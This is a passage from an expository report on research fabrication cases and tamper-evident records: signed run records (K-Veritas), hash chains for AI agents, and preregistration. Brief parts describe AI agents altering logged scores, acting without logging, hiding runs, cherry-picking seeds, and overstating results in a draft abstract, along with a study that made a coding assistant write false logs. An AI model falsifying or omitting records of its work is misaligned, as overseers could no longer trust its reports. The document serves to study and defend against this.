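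The panel did not hold it against Imanishi-Kari that she couldn't explain every oddity years later. Many of the original plates from the Secret Service's own ink tests had broken or faded, and some of the examiners' worksheets were too incomplete for another analyst to check. The panel inferred only that outsiders have difficulty interpreting old scientific records, not that the examiners were wrong.

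In the *ORI Newsletter* (1996), the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) attributed its defeat largely to the rejection of the Secret Service testimony. The panel ruled that ORI had not shown fabrication to be more likely than not, and acknowledged that no hearing can completely rule out wrongdoing. This ruling is narrower than the MIT News report that the panel had found her innocent.

### What reliable time stamps would have settled

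The examiners were trying to work out from ink and paper when a machine had printed a number. If the gamma counters had sent each reading and its time to a server, the panel could have settled the central forensic question by checking whether the readings on the pages dated 1984 existed in 1984. A separate time stamp for each notebook page would have shown when Imanishi-Kari organised the data, so nobody would have confused that date with the date of the measurement.

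Time stamps would not have shown which samples were in the counter. They also would not have resolved O'Toole's original concern about whether the data supported the paper's conclusions.

For paper notebooks, the usual safeguard is a witness's signature. *Ten Simple Rules for a Computational Biologist's Laboratory Notebook* recommends that researchers sign every entry and have a coworker or supervisor cosign it. The cosigner can confirm that the entry existed on a certain day, but may not have seen the experiment.

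AI research agents can also create confusion between the date of a run and the date it was written up. Suppose an agent finishes run 0147 on 14 October but writes its notebook entry on 20 October, after a reviewer asks for it. The late entry isn't a sign of fabrication if a job scheduler, with a clock the agent can't change, recorded that the run ended on 14 October. Without the scheduler's record, an investigator would have only the late entry and the agent's explanation.

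### Francesca Gino: the order of several data files

If several versions of a data file survive, investigators can compare the values directly. In 2021, Harvard Business School received allegations that Gino, a professor there who studied why people lie and cheat, had fabricated data. The case came to involve at least four studies. *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (Carapezza, 2025) reports that an internal investigation found that this research was based on falsified data. Gino denies the allegations.

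*Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) quotes a statement by Gino that Harvard's finding about a 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files. Gino says both forensic experts, including Harvard's own, disagreed with the timeline. The article doesn't describe how the files differed, so readers can't judge from it how strong the comparison was.

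The order in which two versions of a dataset were created affects how a difference between them should be interpreted. Suppose one version shows no effect and the other shows a large one. Somebody may have altered the data to create the effect if the version without it came first, or corrected an error if that version came second. The files' dates alone can't establish the order.

Even when the order is certain, the comparison doesn't show who made the changes or why. If 20 answers changed and all 20 changes favoured the hypothesis, the probability of this by chance is about one in a million, assuming the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way. But a single faulty spreadsheet formula could have changed all 20 in the same direction. Investigators would need to see how the changes were made, for instance in an edit history or a script.

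An accused researcher may also produce another version of the data and say it is the original. Harvard's defamation counterclaim, for example, accuses Gino of giving the university a falsified dataset to rebut the charges. A copy of the original data held by a third party, such as the company that ran an online survey, would help settle such a dispute.

Gino sued Harvard in 2023, and Judge Myong Joun dismissed her defamation claims against the university in September 2024 (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025. On 2 November 2026, Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight remaining claims without a trial. He wrote that Harvard's decision had a "substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis", but emphasised that the ruling did not determine whether Gino had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting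 Trial*).

Later that month, Gino asked Joun to reconsider the ruling on one claim, for breach of contract. She argues that Joun applied the wrong standard, which undermines Harvard's own requirement of "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter test than a preponderance. As of 30 November, Harvard's counterclaim was still pending, as was its request for sanctions over allegations that she destroyed evidence during the investigation. The court is expected to hear evidence before ruling on sanctions.

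### Innocent reasons for missing records

Researchers may face questions about work whose records they were free to discard years earlier. In the Imanishi-Kari case, the panel noted that the federal grant rule required researchers to keep records for three years. Part 93 generally covers misconduct within six years of an allegation, and can reach further back if the researcher has since cited the disputed work for their own potential benefit. Harvard used similar reasoning to investigate Gino's papers from 2012, 2014 and 2015.

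Records can also go missing when people move. MIT's provost told investigators in 1989 that students and postdoctoral researchers in the relevant groups generally took their notebooks with them when they left. MIT therefore couldn't produce those notebooks, although nobody had destroyed them.

Storage media fail, as the Secret Service's plates did, and people forget where they put things. *Imagining the “open” university* describes an attempt to reproduce 50 cancer studies. Many authors were willing to help but had trouble finding their original data, which in one case took a year to get.

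Privacy can be a good reason to withhold data, as with patient records. In March 2020, Molecular Brain began requiring authors to deposit their data, with exceptions for confidential personal information and data owned by someone else. Authors must explain the exception in the paper, and the editors must approve it.

### When a computer could have logged every run

Storage limits, confidentiality and retention policies are less convincing explanations for a missing run record if a computer could have written it automatically. If a record takes 100 kilobytes, the records for all 1,445 trials in Wong's main study would take about 145 megabytes, less than many phone apps. Confidentiality may prevent a laboratory from sharing a dataset, and a retention policy may require deleting it, but the laboratory can usually still keep the time of the run, the commit and the dataset's hash.

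Bayes' rule shows how much this changes the inference. Let F be the share of results that are fabricated before anyone looks for the records, m the chance that the record of a fabricated result is missing, and h the chance that the record of an honest result is missing. Then:

```
P(fabricated | record missing) = F·m / (F·m + (1 − F)·h)
```

The figures below are invented, and all assume that 5% of results are fabricated:

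| Situation | Missing if honest (h) | Missing if fabricated (m) | Probability of fabrication if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old paper notebooks | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Files that researchers save by hand | 10% | 80% | 30% |
| Automatic log | 1% | 80% | 81% |
| Automatic log that is easy to forge | 1% | 20% | 51% |

A missing record is weak evidence of fabrication unless honest researchers rarely lose theirs. It is weaker still when logs are easy to forge, because most fabricators would then forge a record instead of leaving a gap. Easy forgery also makes the records that do exist weaker evidence that an experiment was run as described.

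The third row applies only if the recorder was running. An AI research agent may have run its experiment on a rented machine that the recorder didn't cover, as K-Dense BYOK's agent can, or the recorder may have crashed. An investigator can check whether other runs from the same day and machine have records. If none do, a fault in the recorder is the more likely explanation. A single gap among hundreds of complete records is more suspicious, especially if the missing run produced the paper's main result.

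A researcher may also have chosen not to log a run although logging was easy. Part 93 doesn't list this situation, because there was no record to destroy or withhold. An institution could still count the missing record against the researcher, but would have to prove that the researcher fabricated or falsified something, and did so at least recklessly. The Imanishi-Kari panel drew the same distinction when it said her untidy records might deserve criticism but were not proof of fabrication. A journal or conference can require a run record for every reported number and reject a paper that lacks them, as Miyakawa did with raw data, without proving intent or accusing anyone.

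Missing records are the strongest evidence that a run never happened when several independent ones are missing. A training run would normally leave an entry in the tracker, a job in the cluster's scheduler and a charge on a computing bill. If only the tracker's entry is missing, the run probably took place and the tracker failed or somebody deleted the entry. If all three are missing, the run probably never happened. Similarly, the survey firm's ignorance of LaCour's project was stronger evidence than a lost file. If each record had an independent 5% chance of being lost, an honest researcher would lose all three about once in 8,000 runs. The chance would be far higher if all three were stored on the same disk.

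## K-Veritas: signed run records that the author cannot alter

Investigators usually look for independent records after somebody has questioned a result. Keita and Homan argue that computer science conferences should require such a record with every experimental paper. Authors would submit an *attestation*, a signed statement, which anyone can check, that a particular run record existed in a particular form. To show that reviewers can't recognise real results by looking at them, Keita and Homan print two tables of accuracy scores, neither from real training runs, and ask which one is real.

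Keita and Homan call the missing property *experiment nonrepudiation*. In computer security, nonrepudiation means that the sender of a message can't later deny sending it. In an experiment, it means that an author can't later alter or deny the record of what a computation produced. They also built K-Veritas, a tool that creates these records, so they are partly assessing their own work.

### Six properties and a formula

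Any system that meets six requirements would qualify, not only K-Veritas:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Passivity | The recording software does not change the computation |
| Data blindness | The recording software never accesses the dataset |
| Execution-binding | The record ties the reported numbers to one execution, with hardware activity that fits it |
| Tamper-evidence | A change to any field invalidates the signature |
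| Author-key separation | An independent service holds the signing key |
| Independent verifiability | Anyone can check the record without trusting the author |

The main difference between K-Veritas and an experiment tracker or K-Dense BYOK's log is that the author does not hold the signing key. An author who held it could sign an invented record.

Keita and Homan express the guarantee as a formula. Let R be the record that the software made, and R* the record that an author submits. Then:

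```
P(R* passes verification and R* ≠ R) ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash
```

Here ε_sig is the probability of forging a signature, and ε_hash is the probability of finding two different records with the same hash. Both are practically zero, so an author has almost no chance of altering a record unnoticed.

The formula doesn't give the probability that R is true. If a program prints a false accuracy, R contains it and the signature is still valid. The formula also doesn't cover a paper whose numbers differ from R, or an author who makes two genuine records and cites the better one. It applies only to a limited class of adversaries, which excludes anyone who controls the computer's operating system.

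### From a training run to a signature

One published record, from 8 October 2026, covers the training of a 15-million-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. The training used llama2.c, a small public project. K-Veritas needs no changes to the script. The user puts `kveritas run --seal --` in front of the usual command, and a program called the *observer* monitors the run from the same computer.

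| Captured | In this record |
|---|---|
| Command | `bash kv_run.sh`, which started 24 other processes |
| Time | 06:18 to 08:41 UTC |
| Seed | 1337, on the first line of the output |
| Results | Training loss 1.1897 and validation loss 1.1907 at step 14,000 |
| Hardware activity | 7,200 samples, with GPU use peaking at 99% |
| Files | 66 tracked files, none of them changed by the end of the run |
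| Withheld data | 50 TinyStories files, present only as hashes |
| Number of runs | One made, one kept |

The observer extracts the two losses from the script's printed output. It hashes the source files, the printed output, the metrics and the environment description, then combines the whole session into a single 64-character SHA-256 hash. The signing service receives only this hash, not the stories, the code or the losses.

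The service signs the hash with a *private key*, a secret number that the author never has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching *public key*, but producing a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible. The author receives a signed PDF report and an archive of the source files, and can publish both, as happened here.

To verify a report, a reader runs `kveritas verify report.pdf` or uses a website. The software recomputes the hash from the report and checks it against the signature. If the author has changed the validation loss from 1.1907 to 1.1807, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. Somebody still has to compare the report with the paper, and they could miss a number taken from the wrong source. For example, the paper could give 1.1897 as the validation loss when the signed report records that number as the training loss.

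Sending only a hash protects confidential work, but it means the service can't inspect what it signs. The service relies on the observer, which runs on the author's computer. If an author could alter the observer, the service might sign an invented record. Keita and Homan include a compromised operating system in their list of attacks, but not a compromised observer. Their tool also doesn't fully follow their data-blindness rule, because software has to read a file to hash it. But the data stays on the author's machine, which is probably what most laboratories care about.

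### Does the hardware activity fit the result?

K-Veritas gives each run a coherence score, which measures whether processor, memory and GPU use rise and fall together, as they should in a single computation. It labelled the Llama 2 run coherent with a score of 0.50, and another run coherent with 0.36. Keita and Homan don't report how often the score flags honest runs or passes fake ones, so it is hard to know how far to trust it.

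The number of samples also doesn't match the stated sampling rate. The observer supposedly takes one sample every second, which would give about 8,580 over 2 hours 23 minutes, but the record has 7,200. The record of a much shorter run, of 5 minutes 15 seconds, has 3,136, or about ten per second. There may be a simple explanation, such as a limit on stored samples, but the published fields don't show whether the 7,200 samples cover the whole training run.

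The hardware check can't help with very short runs. One published record covers an evaluation script that ran for 1.8 seconds, with eight samples and no measurable processor time, and K-Veritas reports that it can't judge the run's coherence. The signature still ties the scores to the code that printed them, but a script that only printed invented scores would have left much the same hardware record. AI research agents use many short scripts like this to calculate averages and fill in tables.

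### Counting every run

K-Veritas registers every run with the signing service when it ends, including failed and interrupted runs. If an AI research agent trains a model with twenty seeds under the observer and reports the best score, the signed record will show twenty runs, of which the agent kept one. A reader can then allow for the luck involved in picking the best of twenty scores.

K-Veritas can still undercount runs, sometimes by accident, because it counts commands and one command can train many models. The Llama 2 command, for example, was a shell script. If such a script had trained twenty models in a loop, K-Veritas would presumably have counted one run, and a reader would have to find the loop in the published code.

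The count also seems to cover one session instead of a whole project. The report on the 1.8-second evaluation is one of 22 in the same registry entry, yet it lists only one run. A conference would need the totals from all of a project's sessions, and K-Veritas's public ledger of who signed what might help with that.

A power cut could also stop the observer before it contacts the service, because the run is registered only at its end. Opening the record before the run starts, as Wong's system does, would leave a trace of the unfinished run.

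### A hash chain for several AI agents

K-Veritas can also record the actions of AI agents in a hash chain, where each entry's hash also covers the previous one. Here is an invented chain with three entries and shortened hashes:

```
start                                       hash a41c
1   a41c + "run 0147, seed 42: 83.0"        hash 7be2
2   7be2 + "run 0148, seed 43: 81.4"        hash 19d0
3   19d0 + "write table: 83.0"              hash c35f
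```

The service signs the start of the chain and, when the session closes, the last hash, c35f. Suppose the AI research agent later changes the 81.4 to 82.9. Entry 2 no longer produces 19d0, and the verifier reports a fault there. If the agent recalculates every later hash to match, the chain no longer ends in c35f and the signature check fails. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 would then have to follow 7be2 instead of 19d0.

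Several AI agents can share one chain, and each can create helpers. Every entry records which agent acted, and an entry for a new helper also identifies the helper. A verifier can therefore reconstruct which agent created which, and nobody can reassign an action to a different agent without being detected.

Before the session starts, someone lists the kinds of action the log must include, such as tool calls, file changes and messages, and the service signs the list. When an agent requests one of these actions, the recording software must log it before allowing it. Keita and Homan don't consider it enough to instruct the agent to log its own work, because the agent could act without adding an entry.

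This order protects the request better than the result, because the software can only add a command's output after the command has run. The guarantee also covers only what is on the signed list. If the list includes tool calls but not file changes, the log will show that an agent ran `train.py` but not that the script overwrote `metrics.json`.

### Signed logs with missing entries

A hash chain protects log entries only after they are written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding assistant, and made aider write false logs. In 14 sessions it left out the language model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times. An outside signature wouldn't have helped, because the logs were already false when the software calculated the hashes.

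Dai and colleagues also separately logged the messages between the assistant and the model, and comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsehoods. The same comparison revealed an ordinary fault in another coding assistant, SWE-agent, which rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 sessions, 19 logs were incomplete because of this or a similar rejection.

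The person running the experiment could also rewrite the separate log. Dai and colleagues therefore obtained the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the separate log exactly. For an AI research agent, such copies would confirm what the model wrote, but not that a training run took place on a local GPU.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that, in general, reading an agent's signed log can't establish that the log is complete. Two histories can have identical logs even though the agent did something unlogged in one of them, and anyone who reads only the log has to reach the same conclusion about both. In an invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails while the company's mail server lists four. Even the server's record doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account.

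A claim about completeness is easier to disprove than to support. If a paper claims that an agent made only six training runs, a seventh in the cluster's job list contradicts it, provided the job clearly belongs to that agent and project. To support the claim, a reader needs evidence that the agent couldn't have trained a model anywhere else. Zhao and colleagues recommend agreeing beforehand on what a claim covers, which records would settle it, and who writes them.

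### What the scheme covers

| Problem | Effect of K-Veritas |
|---|---|
| The author changes a number in the paper | The paper no longer matches the signed record |
| The author edits the log after the run | The signature fails |
| The author hides runs made under the observer | The count of runs includes them |
| A script only pretends to train a model | Low hardware activity may expose it |
| The author makes runs outside the observer | None |
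| The operating system or hardware reports false activity | None |
| Somebody steals the signing key | None; the thief can sign any record |
| The experiment is badly designed | None |

The signed record also starts with whatever data file the program reads. LaCour's published effect did come from the posted dataset, so K-Veritas would have produced a valid record of that analysis, but the record could not have shown that the survey behind the data never took place.

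### Objections to requiring signed records

Some researchers will object to the extra work. Keita and Homan reply that adding a prefix to a command takes about as much effort as adding a logging library, and that wasted follow-up research is a far greater loss. Their argument is plausible for the researcher's time, but they don't report how much the observer slows a run.

Keita and Homan accept that determined cheats will look for ways around any system, but argue that K-Veritas makes cheating harder because a text editor is no longer enough. A cheat would have to run a real computation or compromise the operating system. They think a convincing fake takes most of the work of real research, which seems too optimistic because an author could train a mediocre model and have the script print a better score. The false line would be in the archived code, so the deterrent depends on the author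 publishing that code and on somebody reading it.

Keita and Homan propose a minimal record for companies that are unwilling to disclose their hardware or methods. It contains only the final metrics, times, software versions and seeds. Because it omits hardware activity, readers lose the evidence that a computation of the right size took place.

Keita and Homan take seriously the objection that a central signing service could gain too much power over which results count as legitimate. They want an independent non-profit to maintain the standard, and eventually several services to issue signatures. They also say that signatures should only inform reviewers, so a paper without one could still be accepted. This is hard to reconcile with the last stage of their plan. Signed records would be optional at first, then expected, and finally required, with conferences rejecting papers that lack them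 or giving those papers extra scrutiny. They expect this to take three to eight years.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a way to avoid relying on a single signer. Each outside service that an AI agent contacts signs its own receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. A cloud company could issue a receipt for every GPU job, and an author who omitted some jobs would have to explain the extra receipts. The method doesn't help when the agent uses the laboratory's own computers, because no outside service is involved.

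Conferences ask for much less. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a statement about the use of AI and encourages authors to submit code, but reviewers don't have to look at the code. According to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), no major journal requires authors to submit a trace of the research process. Voluntary sharing has had limited success. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at security conferences, in which 40% came with code or other materials, and only 44% of those materials worked.

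A conference could start with a simpler rule, such as the checklist that Ding and colleagues propose, where authors report the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them. These would be declared records, but a conference can act more easily on a false number in a signed submission form than on a number that was never reported.

### Committing the plan before the experiments

A signed run record doesn't show whether the author chose the hypothesis after seeing the result. To show that the hypothesis came first, the author has to commit to a plan before the runs, which is called *preregistration*. Keita and Homan consider signed records and preregistration complementary, because a plan doesn't prove that the reported numbers came from the planned runs.

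Ko Fujimura's protocol in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* applies preregistration to AI research agents. In five projects, an agent chose its own question, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. It had to commit each plan before running the experiments that used it, keep append-only records, label each claim as exploratory or not, and list the hash of every file. An AI reviewer built on another company's model then reran each draft's analysis and checked that the plans came before the results.

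In the last project, the agent studied whether satellite data helped match wetlands with similar water conditions. Before it had any results, it wrote a rule for when an improvement would count. It also planned control tests, some with shuffled data. The controls produced changes as large as the real data did, but the draft's abstract presented the improvement without applying the rule. The reviewer noticed, and the agent rewrote its conclusion to say it had not established an improvement. K-Veritas would not have detected this problem, because the reviewer could reproduce all the numbers.

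The plans covered only part of each paper, because the agent labelled 54 of its 83 claims exploratory. The agent's records also contained mistakes. In three projects, after software condensed its conversation history, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura used times recorded by a separate agent instead.

Fujimura also departed from the original plan, which was to count five projects, exclude an earlier pilot and report every project that started. After seeing three results, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and drop the fifth project. The pilot had used the same models and instructions, so the change may be reasonable, but the pilot's result was already known. Readers can judge the change because Fujimura disclosed it.

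A plan also needs a reliable date. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a plan dated only by the history of its Git repository, and acknowledges that this is weaker than external registration. Whoever controls a repository can backdate a commit or rewrite the history. An outside registry, or a signing service that received the plan's hash, could record a date that the author cannot change.

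Software can help researchers keep to a plan. The experiment program in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) will not start unless the plan exactly matches the latest committed version. After one part of that study had failed four times, the researchers committed to a last attempt. It also failed, and they recorded the result as missing, as they had said they would. Anyone can still commit a new plan and continue, but the commit history would normally show the change.

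The plan should also mention earlier trials. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) covers studies in which AI agents are the subjects. It proposes a form that fixes the model, its settings and the exact prompts, and requires researchers to disclose pilot tests. Without that disclosure, a researcher could try fifty prompts, register the one that worked and present the repeat as a fresh test.

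A plan and a signed count of runs are more useful together than either is alone. Suppose the plan for the learning-rate paper specifies three seeds for each schedule, six runs in total, and the signed record lists nine. A reader can ask about the other three. But if the author had secretly tried twenty seeds before registering the plan and then named the three best, the record would still match the plan. A conference could make this much harder by assigning the seeds after the author registers the plan.
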